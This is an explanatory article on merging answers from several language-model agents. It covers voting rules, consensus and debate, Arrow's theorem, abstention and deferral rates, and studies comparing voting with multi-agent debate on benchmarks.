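# Combining the answers of several language-model agents without consensus, and deciding when to abstain

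## Several answers and one decision

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Most systems pick each piece partly at random, so one model can give two different answers to the same question. Models from different companies also differ. Developers use this variation by putting a question to several models, or to one model several times, and merging the replies into a single result, in the hope that scattered mistakes will cancel out. Merging is difficult when the replies conflict.

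An agent here is one language model, or one sampled run of a model, that gives its own output on a question. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for systems that also plan, use tools and keep a memory, but these abilities don't matter for combining answers.

In self-consistency, all the agents are runs of one model. The model writes out its reasoning many times, and the most common answer wins. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used 40 runs per question. All four models it tested did better at arithmetic than they did with a single run that always took the most likely next token, and accuracy rose with the number of runs. Other systems mix models. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combined Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B,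 which come from three developers. Kaesberg and colleagues' set-up falls in between, with three copies of one Llama 3 model, each instructed to play a different expert. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, found that research on debating agents usually uses copies of one model. Copies are convenient, but they are likely to share the model's mistakes.

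### What goes in and what comes out

An agent may output a single label, such as option C on a multiple-choice test. It may instead rank several answers, as each run of the model does in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025). Or it may assign a probability to every option. Wang, Xie and their co-authors asked for these probabilities in the prompt, because many commercial models do not expose the probabilities they compute internally. When a reply was unreadable, which happened 0.77% of the time, their system treated all the options as equally likely. Probabilities obtained this way are rough and can change with the wording of the prompt.

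Free text is harder because it takes some judgement to tell whether two agents agree. One set-up in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another model to decide. Its instructions are to count abbreviations and spelling variants as the same answer, and a different date or a partial overlap as disagreement.

These forms carry different amounts of information. Probabilities yield a ranking, and a ranking yields a top label, but nobody can recover the probabilities from the label. An agent that gives option A a probability of 0.60 casts the same vote as one that gives it 0.99.

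An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that turns the agents' outputs into one group output. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) defines it using social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Each of *n* agents submits a ballot that ranks the options in a set *A*, which contains at least two. The full list of ballots is the profile, and the rule is a function that assigns a non-empty, ordered subset of *A* to every possible profile. Copying agent 1's ranking satisfies this definition, as does choosing the option that most agents rank first, which is plurality voting. Most of the 52 multi-agent systems that Zhao and colleagues reviewed in 2024 either let one designated agent decide or used plurality voting.

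Because the output must be non-empty, a rule of this kind has to name at least one option for every profile, however badly the agents disagree. A system that may decline to answer needs a wider range of outputs than this definition allows.

### Debating until everyone agrees

In each round of a debate, agents read each other's answers and may revise their own. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early and influential version. Each agent first answers alone. The system then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer, and it can repeat this step. With three agents and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. On grade-school word problems, the three figures were 85.0%,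 77.0% and 81.0%. The agents were versions of ChatGPT from that time, and both tasks would be easy for a current model, so these results mainly explain why debate became popular.

Du and colleagues wanted the debate to end in one common answer. They reasoned that someone who checks a biography against several sources trusts the facts on which the sources match and looks harder at the rest. In their experiments, debating agents likewise tended to drop biographical claims on which they contradicted each other. The procedure does not guarantee that the agents will converge, but they almost always did. The researchers attributed this to the models being "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

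A system can also use agreement to decide when to end a debate. Under consensus stopping, it ends the debate and acts as soon as all agents give the same answer. This tends to be quick. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, debates that had to end in some level of agreement averaged 1.42 rounds. Debates that ended in a vote averaged 3.38, partly because agents could not vote until they had talked for three rounds. Agents may never agree, so nearly every system caps the number of rounds, as Tillmann (2025) found in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*.

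Consensus is common in this literature, but it is not the most common way to settle a debate. Motger and colleagues found 97 debate designs with an explicit method for reaching the final answer:

- 46.4% took a majority vote.
- 20.6% had the agents talk until they were unanimous.
- 13.4% had a judge, usually another model, weigh the arguments.
- 10.3% scored the candidate answers and took the best.
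- 5.2% used a weighted vote.
- 4.1% averaged numerical answers.

The survey also records who makes the final decision in all 151 designs in its sample. The agents decide collectively in 52.3% of them, and a judge decides in 39.1%. Another 4.0% attempt a collective decision and use a judge if that fails. The rest fit none of these descriptions. The literature search ended in July 2025, so newer designs are missing.

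Figures like these depend on what "consensus" means, and usage varies. Tillmann uses the word to mean that nobody disagrees with a proposed solution. Kaesberg and colleagues distinguish majority consensus (more than 50% of agents), supermajority consensus (more than 66%) and unanimity. Zhao and colleagues classify consensus under plurality voting. The strict sense is the useful one for the rest of the subject, because consensus stopping waits for every agent to agree.

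Consensus stopping fails when all the agents agree on a wrong answer. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from one model and stops if they match. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, a small model (Qwen3-8B) was unanimous from the start on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. No debate had taken place, so persuasion cannot explain these errors. Debate can also lead agents to agree on a wrong answer. The three-developer ensemble in *From Debate to Decision* began with disagreement on 1,963 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with ten options per question. After three rounds of revision, all the agents agreed on an incorrect answer to 469 of them (23.9%). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces false agreement to statistical dependence between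 the agents, which fits the first case, and to a learned tendency to conform, which fits the second.

### Answering, listing candidates or declining

A system that does not require agreement can still return one answer, since any voting rule will supply one. It can also return a set of candidates or defer. The system in *From Debate to Decision* can do all three. After the debate, it keeps every option that the agents jointly rate as plausible enough. If one option is left, the system acts on it. If several are left, a person chooses from the shortened list. If none is left, a person reviews the question from scratch.

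A list of candidate answers is useful only while it is short. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes setting a maximum length in advance and deferring whenever the list exceeds it. For long written answers, keeping the candidates can mean keeping whole documents. Microsoft's Model Council, available to early-access users of Copilot, sends one research question to GPT and Claude agents, keeps both reports in full, adds a summary of where they agree and differ, and leaves the decision to the user.

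To abstain is to give no answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three reasons to do so. The question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge to answer with confidence, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Disagreement between agents is mostly relevant to the second reason, because the question typically has a correct answer and the agents may not have found it.

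To defer, or escalate, is to abstain and pass the question to a human, often an expert such as a clinician, or to another system. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a question, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. The recipient has to do the work, so deferring is worthwhile only when a wrong answer would be worse than the extra work.

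### Three rates and an ambiguous word

Three numbers describe how a system that can decline behaves. The answer rate is the share of questions the system answers itself. The error among answered is the share of the answered questions that it answers wrongly. The wrong-action rate is the share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong. The third is the product of the other two:

wrong-action rate = answer rate × error among answered

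Suppose a system would get 20 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. The table gives invented results for that system under four policies.

| Policy | Answered | Wrong | Answer rate | Error among answered | Wrong-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Defer 50 questions at random | 50 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Defer the 50 least certain questions | 50 | 4 | 50% | 8% | 4% |
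| Answer only 10, badly chosen | 10 | 3 | 10% | 30% | 3% |

Random deferral halves the wrong-action rate but does not make the system's answers more reliable. The last policy has the lowest wrong-action rate and the least reliable answers. The error rate among answered cases matters more to a patient who receives an answer, while the wrong-action rate matters more to a hospital that counts mistakes per thousand cases.

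*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single score can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model looks better if the score is wrong answers as a share of all questions, at 0.05% against 8%. The second looks better if the score is correct answers, at 72% of all questions against 4.95%. Neither score shows which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. The paper therefore compares systems at the same answer rate, and any claim that one abstaining system beats another deserves that check.

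The original papers use the word "coverage" in two senses. In work on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, coverage is the answer rate. In work on conformal prediction, a family of methods for producing lists of candidate answers, coverage is the share of questions whose list contains the correct answer. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) uses both senses for a data set of requests to voice assistants. It reports 90.4% coverage for a conformal method, whose lists contained the correct category for that share of requests and averaged 1.67 categories. It also reports 94.0% coverage for a selective method, which answered that share of requests with one category each.

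A system that lists all four options on every four-option question has perfect coverage in the conformal sense but never commits to an answer. From here on, "answer rate" means the share of questions answered, and "set coverage" means the share of questions whose list contains the correct answer.

### A running example

Three agents face one multiple-choice question with options A to D, and each gives a probability for every option.

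| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Agent 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Agent 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Agents 1 and 2 narrowly favour A, and both give B 0.40. Agent 3 strongly favours B and almost rules out A.

How much of this information a system gets depends on what it collects from the agents. If it collects only labels, it gets A, A and B, without the near-ties or the 0.90. If it collects rankings, it gets A-B-C-D twice and B-A-C-D once, which shows that every agent ranks B first or second, but not how strongly any agent prefers one option to another. If it collects the full probabilities, it could average the three rows or keep every option that meets some threshold. Under consensus stopping, the agents would go into another round, where agent 3 might switch to A or persuade the other two to switch to B.

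The table does not show which answer is right. Agent 3 may have worked out something that the others missed, or it may give 0.90 for everything. To tell which, we need a record of how the agents did on earlier questions with known answers.

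## Voting rules, and what they do when there is no clear winner

When there is no record of the agents' past performance, the obvious way to combine conflicting answers is to count every agent equally. With two options, the one with more votes wins, and ties are the only complication. With three or more, sensible ways of counting can produce different winners from the same ballots.

Suppose nine agents rank three options:

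- Four agents rank them A, B, C.
- Three agents rank them C, B, A.
- Two agents rank them B, C, A.

The table shows what six voting rules make of this profile.

| Rule | What each agent submits | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One label | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Absolute majority (5 votes needed) | One label | 4 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Approval, if each agent approves its top two | A set of labels | 4 | 9 | 5 | B |
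| Borda count | A ranking | 8 | 11 | 8 | B |
| Instant-runoff, final round | A ranking | 4 | Eliminated | 5 | C |
| Pairwise contests won | A ranking | 0 | 2 | 1 | B |

### How each rule counts

Plurality voting picks the label with the most votes. Papers on self-consistency usually call this "majority voting", although the winner may have far fewer than half the votes. Here A wins with four votes even though the other five agents all rank it last.

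An absolute majority is more than half of all votes. The ballot is the same as for plurality, but with nine agents an option needs five votes to win. No option has five, so there is no winner under this rule.

Approval voting lets each agent submit a set of acceptable options and elects the one with the most approvals. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, as *Geometric Comparisons of Electoral Rules Under Feedback* (2026) points out, and that decision can change the result. If all nine agents approve their top two, B wins with nine approvals. If the four agents who favour A approve only that option, B and C tie at five. The decision also changes the result for the three agents in the running example. If they approve every option they give a probability of at least 0.50, A wins by two approvals to one. If the cut-off is 0.30, B wins by three to two.

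The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second one and third none. B wins with 11 points because seven agents rank it second and nobody ranks it last. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable options, so an option that most agents rank first can lose. If three agents rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B beats A by seven points to six.

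Other point scales can give different results. Reciprocal-rank voting awards 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, so first places matter more than under Borda. In the nine-agent profile it elects A, with 5.67 points against 5.50 for B and 5.33 for C. Two of the studies below use the term "ranked voting" for different rules. Kaesberg and colleagues add up the ranks, which is equivalent to a Borda count, while Cho, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *RoundTable*, use reciprocal ranks.

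Instant-runoff voting also starts from rankings. If no option has more than half of the first places, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot. It repeats this until one option has a majority. In the example, B has the fewest first places, with two, so it is eliminated. Both of its ballots transfer to C, which then beats A by five to four.

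Pairwise voting uses the rankings to compare each pair of options. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three. An option that beats every other one is called a Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting eliminated B because it counts only first places when determining which option to drop.

Borda and pairwise voting agree here, but they don't always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which C beats every other candidate head to head, although it beats B by only 11 to 10. B has bigger wins elsewhere and gets 44 Borda points to C's 38. Voting theorists still disagree about which of the two should win.

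### Ties and cycles

All of these rules can end in a tie, and implementations handle ties differently. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark of how models fill in ballots, orders the options in advance and elects the tied option that comes first. This always yields a winner, but the order contains no information about the question.

*Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* breaks ties using the model's own confidence. For each tied answer, it adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens (the pieces of text it generates) and picks the answer with the highest sum. Each extra token can only lower the sum, so this favours short answers. With commercial models that don't expose these probabilities, the model itself chooses between the tied answers. Kaesberg and colleagues instead have the agents discuss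 for another round and vote again. If there is still no decision after the last permitted round, they use the first agent's answer.

Pairwise voting has a further problem. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the standard example, with three agents and three options:

- Agent 1 ranks them A, B, C.
- Agent 2 ranks them B, C, A.
- Agent 3 ranks them C, A, B.

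A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner.

Several rules are designed to resolve cycles. Minimax picks the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise results one at a time, starting with the most lopsided, and skips any that would complete a cycle. Neither helps in this example, because all three defeats are equally large. No rule that treats all agents alike and all options alike has a basis for picking one option here, because replacing A with B, B with C and C with A throughout gives the same three ballots, just from different agents. For example, plurality gives each option one vote, and Borda gives each three points.

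*Beyond Arrow* (2026) recounts that in 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a condition that is enough to prevent cycles. In one version, if an odd number of agents submit strict rankings, and any three options include one that no agent ranks last of the three, the pairwise majorities cannot form a cycle. The nine-agent profile meets this condition because no agent ranks B last, but the three-agent example does not, since each option comes last once.

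*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reviews literature that finds cycles are common when the options are nearly equal in quality. The paper itself looks for cycles in a single model's pairwise comparisons of texts, where the model can choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If each agent instead gives one complete ranking, no agent's ranking can contain a cycle, but the group's combined preferences still can.

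### Arrow's theorem

These difficulties are not specific to the rules above. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every possible profile and always returns a coherent ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter ranks X above Y, so does the group.
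- Whether the group ranks X above Y depends only on how the voters rank X against Y, and not on where they place other options.
- No single voter's ranking decides the outcome every time.

*Beyond Arrow* describes the third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the most demanding. Both plurality and instant-runoff violate it in the nine-agent profile. A wins under plurality, but if the losing option B is removed, its two votes go to C, and C beats A by five to four. C wins under instant-runoff, but if the losing option A is removed, B beats C by six to three. In multiple-choice questions, adding or removing a wrong option can therefore change the group's answer even if no agent changes how it ranks the others.

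Pairwise voting satisfies independence but can produce cycles. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) shows that any rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions except coherence can produce a cycle through every available option.

People disagree about how much Arrow's theorem matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* describes a tradition, following the political scientist William Riker, that takes the theorem to show that "the will of the people" is incoherent. Others reply that nobody should expect a voting procedure to meet all the conditions. Tillmann applies the theorem to language models and infers that they have no optimal decision procedure.

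For questions with a correct answer, that inference seems too strong. The theorem is about whether a rule meets certain conditions across all possible profiles, and accuracy is not one of those conditions. Always copying agent 1 meets every condition except the last, but it is a bad rule if agent 1 is usually wrong. Plurality breaks independence but may still be right 95% of the time on some set of questions. If one rule is more accurate than the others on the questions we care about, it is the best rule for that purpose, whatever it does on other profiles. Researchers have to measure which rule that is and whether the difference is large enough to matter.

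### Do ranked ballots improve accuracy?

*Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency* tested whether a model's second and third choices contain useful information. The baseline was ordinary self-consistency. In the ranked versions, each response listed several answers in order of likelihood, and instant-runoff, Borda or reciprocal-rank voting combined the lists. Every version, including the baseline, sampled eight responses per question from one model and was tested on three multiple-choice and three open-ended benchmarks.

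Small and older models gained the most. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the best ranked-voting rule raised accuracy from 60.13% to 65.08% for Qwen-2.5-3B, from 68.04% to 71.55% for Llama 3 8B, and from 71.36% to 76.69% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, accuracy rose from 86.93% to 87.41%. Gains also varied by task. With Llama 3 8B, accuracy rose from 24.00% to 35.33% on unscrambling words, but from 86.77% to 87.46% at best on grade-school science questions.

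Some of this improvement may not come from the extra ranks, because the ranked versions also used different worked examples in the prompt, in which the model discussed each candidate before ranking them. To check for this, the researchers sampled a single ranked response and took its top answer. This did not reliably help, and it made results worse on WikiData, a benchmark of factual questions, which suggests that the voting was important. But when they varied the number of candidates on each list, the ranked versions beat the baseline on WikiData even with only one candidate, and a list of one contains no more ranking information than an ordinary vote. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the ranked versions needed at least two candidates to beat the baseline, as you would expect if the improvement came from second choices.

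Zhao and colleagues compared voting rules more cleanly by applying each rule to the same ballots. In their 2024 experiments, ten agents running the same model ranked the options independently. The researchers repeated this for eight models and three multiple-choice benchmarks, and compared each rule with using one randomly chosen agent's ballot. The models are now old, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest.

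Voting usually helped, but the gains varied widely. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.6% with one ballot to 82.5% with plurality voting. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it rose from 46.9% to 47.3%. Llama 3 70B gained less than one percentage point on MMLU under any of the rules that count rankings.

The choice of rule mattered much less than I might suggest by working through profiles where every rule disagrees.

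Across all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the six rules that count rankings, including plurality, scored within 2.3 points of each other. No rule was consistently best. On MMLU-Pro, Borda was the best of the six for Llama 3 8B (24.5%, against 22.2% for plurality) and the worst for GLM-4 9B (34.8%, against 36.7% for instant-runoff). Agents running the same model tend to produce similar ballots, and when most ballots agree, every sensible rule gives the same answer.

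A few other results from this study are useful:

- Three agents were usually enough to get most of the benefit, although Borda needed a few more.
- When the researchers replaced some of the ten agents with ones that voted at random, most rules held up until about four were unreliable. Plurality did at least as well as the more sophisticated rules.
- Borda and ranked pairs were better than plurality at keeping the correct answer near the top of the group's ranking. This matters if the system returns a shortlist.
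- Asking for numerical scores instead of rankings often hurt small models. Mistral 7B got 53.1% on a science benchmark with scores, against 71.0% for a single ranked ballot.

### Voting compared with consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues compared four voting rules with three levels of consensus, using three agents that discuss each question first. They found that voting scored 13.2 points higher on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Both figures are averages over three benchmarks, for the smaller of the two models they tested.

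The table breaks these averages down and, like the paper's averages, leaves out approval voting. The last column gives results for a single agent that reasons step by step. The mathematics row comes from *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis that reports the same experiments with some additions and is therefore not an independent replication.

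| Benchmark | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B | One agent, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
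| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |
| Hard mathematics | 8.4 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 23.2 | 26.7 |

Most of the 13.2-point advantage comes from MuSR, where voting leads by 26.4 points with the 8B model. But the 8B model often failed to follow the instructions for this task when it worked alone or under consensus, and Kaesberg's thesis urges caution about the result for that reason. The 70B model did not have this problem, and with it consensus is slightly ahead on MuSR. Across the same three reasoning benchmarks, voting leads by an average of 4.4 points with the 70B model, and all of that lead comes from SQuAD 2.0. On knowledge tasks, the lead of consensus shrinks to 0.7 points, less than the typical variation between runs.

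The mathematics results point the other way from the headline. Mathematics is a reasoning task if anything is, but consensus beats voting by 11.2 points with the larger model. (The thesis also has a list of takeaways that reverses its main finding and credits voting with the knowledge tasks. Its tables and abstract do not.)

SQuAD 2.0 asks agents to find an answer in a passage, and some of its questions have no answer there. Voting did better on the answerable questions, while consensus did better on the unanswerable ones, especially when it was stricter. Kaesberg suggests that when voting, one agent proposes a plausible but wrong answer and the others vote for it, whereas a chain of agents that must each agree is more likely to catch the mistake.

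It is hard to tell how much the decision rule contributed to these results, because voting agents also had to talk for longer before deciding, and the two procedures extracted the final answer differently. In the table, a single agent using the larger model beat both voting and consensus on five of the seven benchmarks, which suggests that the choice between them was not the main issue for that model.

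Approval voting did badly for a different reason. Agents tended to approve nearly everything, so the options tied. On MMLU with the 8B model, the agents reached a decision in their first vote in 26.67% of cases and in their second in 14.33%. In the other 59%, they had not decided when the discussion hit its limit. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency*, which derived approvals from ranked lists, found that approval voting did about as well as ordinary voting. The problem therefore seems to be that models approve options too readily when they can approve as many as they like, and a limit on the number of approvals might fix it.

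### Abstaining when the vote is unclear

When a vote ends in a tie and the system breaks it by alphabetical order or by which agent spoke first, it is guessing between the tied options. The same is true of a perfectly balanced cycle. When there is no majority, one option may still be ahead, but at least half the agents did not vote for it. All three cases are natural points to abstain, because the votes alone show that the agents have not settled the question, without any estimate of their confidence.

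*Voting Methods* treats the possibility that a majority rule names no winner as an important problem. It is important in an election, where somebody has to take office, but a system that can defer does not have to choose a winner. In the nine-agent profile, the system could report that no option has a majority and pass the question to a person, noting that B beats both alternatives head to head.

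Abstaining only on ties won't prevent most errors. With eight responses from Llama 3 8B, 5.08% of CommonsenseQA questions ended in a tie under ordinary voting, and the system got 21.29% of all questions wrong. Even if every tie-break had picked a wrong answer, abstaining on ties would still have left 16.21% of all questions answered wrongly. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some tie-breaks pick the correct answer.

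Ranked ballots reduced the tie rate in that experiment to between 2.29% and 4.42%, depending on the rule. Ranking doesn't always reduce ties, however. With Kaesberg and colleagues' three agents, 8.83% of ranked votes on MMLU needed another round, compared with 0.67% of votes for a single answer. Fewer ties are not obviously better for a system that can abstain, because a finer point scale that separates two options by a fraction of a point hides how close the result was.

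Requiring an absolute majority catches more of the doubtful cases, since two options tied for first place cannot both have more than half the votes. How large a majority to require depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

Whether a tie is a good reason to defer also depends on its cause. If agents had to choose one answer, a tie between two answers is some evidence that the question is hard. But when every agent approves every option, the tie is mostly a result of the ballot format, and a system that deferred whenever this happened would have deferred on 59% of the MMLU questions above.

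Some systems have to act even when there is no clear winner. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes one that always reaches a decision. When it has to force the outcome, it attaches a minority report and a list of conditions for reopening the question, so the user at least learns that the agents did not really agree.

### Questions without a correct answer

The cases so far have had a correct answer, so we could count how often a rule found it. If three agents represent three people choosing a restaurant, there is no correct answer. We can still check whether a rule treats people equally, or whether it ignores an option that everyone prefers.

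In Cho and colleagues' experiments, which voting rule looked best depended on whether rules were judged by total benefit or by equality. Three GPT-4o-mini agents, each wanting a different good, negotiated over how to divide three goods. After ten rounds, unanimous voting had achieved 48.48% of the highest possible total benefit, while the other five rules achieved between 76.95% and 79.91%. Under unanimity any agent could block a change, so the old division stayed in place in 93% of rounds. But unanimity also gave the most equal results, with the worst-off agent getting 87.96% as much benefit as the best-off one, compared with 58% to 67% under the other rules.

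A language model that merges people's preferences has to make the same kind of choice, often without anyone noticing. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus on this. In each case two users had rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. The study focused on cases where two common rules disagree. The additive rule picks the option with the highest total rating. The least-misery rule looks at the lower of the two ratings for each option and picks the option where that is highest. One of the cases looked like this:

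| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| User 2 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, which user 2 loves and user 1 dislikes. Least misery picks D, which both find tolerable.

When the prompt named the rule, the models applied it correctly in all 1,500 trials. When asked to choose a reasonable rule themselves, they always made a recommendation, but their recommendations differed. On artificial ratings, GPT's choice matched the additive rule in 79.2% of cases, Qwen's in 81.0% and Claude's in 52.8%. On real film ratings, the figures were 58.3%, 86.0% and 40.5%. When Du repeated an identical prompt that left the rule open, the recommendation changed in 8.0% of cases for GPT, 10.0% for Qwen and 20.4% for Claude.

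These problems involved only two users and numerical ratings, and larger groups or preferences in ordinary language might cause errors in applying a rule too. Still, the results suggest that developers who want a particular rule should name it or compute the result in ordinary code, because a model that can apply every rule perfectly may still choose a different one than they intended.

The models could also leave the decision to the users. When the prompt said that the users wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, GPT made a recommendation in 0.08% of the conflicting cases, and Claude and Qwen never did. Instead, the models almost always explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. When both users had the same favourite, the models usually recommended it despite the same instruction (100% of cases for GPT, 98.5% for Claude and 82.8% for Qwen).

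## Whether agents should confer before the vote

A system can collect votes before the agents see each other's answers, after they debate, or both. Debate could help if agents recognise a better answer when they read one. It could also do harm, because an agent that simply adopts the majority's answer no longer adds an independent opinion to the vote.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the benefit of debating from the benefit of having several answers to count. They built a mathematical model of debate, then compared voting and debating on the same benchmarks.

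### A model in which debate is neutral

The model represents an agent's belief as a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive weight for each option. The ratios between the weights give the agent's average probabilities, and the sum of the weights determines how firmly the agent holds them. Weights of 2 and 1 favour the first option by two to one, as do weights of 200 and 100, but a few new answers would hardly change the belief of an agent with the larger weights.

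A debate runs as follows:

1. Each agent draws a set of probabilities from its Dirichlet distribution and samples an answer from them. Its overall chance of giving a particular answer is that option's weight divided by the total weight.
2. Each agent counts the answers it can see, including its own, and adds the counts to its weights.
3. The agents answer again using their new weights.

Suppose three agents choose between two options, and each puts a weight of 2 on the correct option and 1 on the wrong one, so its belief in the correct option is 2/3. Each agent then sees all three answers, which raises its total weight from 3 to 6. If *c* of the answers are correct, its new belief in the correct option is (2 + *c*)/6.

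| Correct answers in the first round | Probability | New belief in the correct answer | Chance that the next majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 0.333 | 0.259 |
| 1 | 6/27 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 0.667 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 0.833 | 0.926 |
| Average | | 0.667 | 0.724 |

On average, two of the three answers are correct, so the expected new belief is (2 + 2)/6, which is 2/3 again. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Some debates move the belief towards the truth and others move it away, but these changes balance on average because an agent in this model adds a count for each answer it reads without checking whether the answer is right.

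Debate leaves the agents' average belief unchanged but makes the vote slightly less accurate. A majority of the three agents is right 74.1% of the time before the debate and 72.4% after one round. All the agents have updated on the same three answers, so an unlucky first round misleads all of them, and their later mistakes cancel less often.

The theorem assumes that an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. Identical agents that all see each other meet this condition. The agents in the running example do not, since agent 3 gives B a probability of 0.90 and the group average is 0.57. If B is correct and each agent's weights add up to 3, one round raises the expected belief of agents 1 and 2 from 0.40 to 0.48 and lowers that of agent 3 from 0.90 to 0.73, but the group average stays at 0.57. Choi and colleagues extend their result to mixed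 groups using a collective measure of belief, so differences between agents are not enough to make the group improve.

Voting has a better guarantee in the same model. If the correct answer is each agent's most likely one, the accuracy of a vote approaches 100% as the number of agents grows, even if each agent gives that answer less than half the time. The main bound applies only with more than *K*/Δ² agents, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the correct answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 0.2, that means more than 100 agents, though a separate bound covers smaller groups. The guarantee also assumes that agents err independently, but real language models make many of the same errors even before they confer.

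### Voting and debate on the same benchmarks

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of one small model on seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, word problems, medicine, formal logic, common sense (two benchmarks), and judgements about which of two chatbot replies is better. They tried three forms of debate. In the decentralised form, every agent sees every answer. In the sparse form, each agent sees only some answers. In the centralised form, one agent reads the others' answers and writes the updated response. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

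| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote without debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Decentralised debate, 2 rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Decentralised debate, 5 rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6 | 67.5 |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.7 | 56.7 |

Voting without debate had the best average for both models and took less computation. But for Qwen, the whole gap comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best debate setting scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, that debate setting averaged 73.4% and voting averaged 73.2%. The evidence for voting is stronger with Llama, where voting still leads the best debate setting by 2.3 points when arithmetic is excluded.

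The average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. The model does not explain why centralised debate did worse than a single agent.

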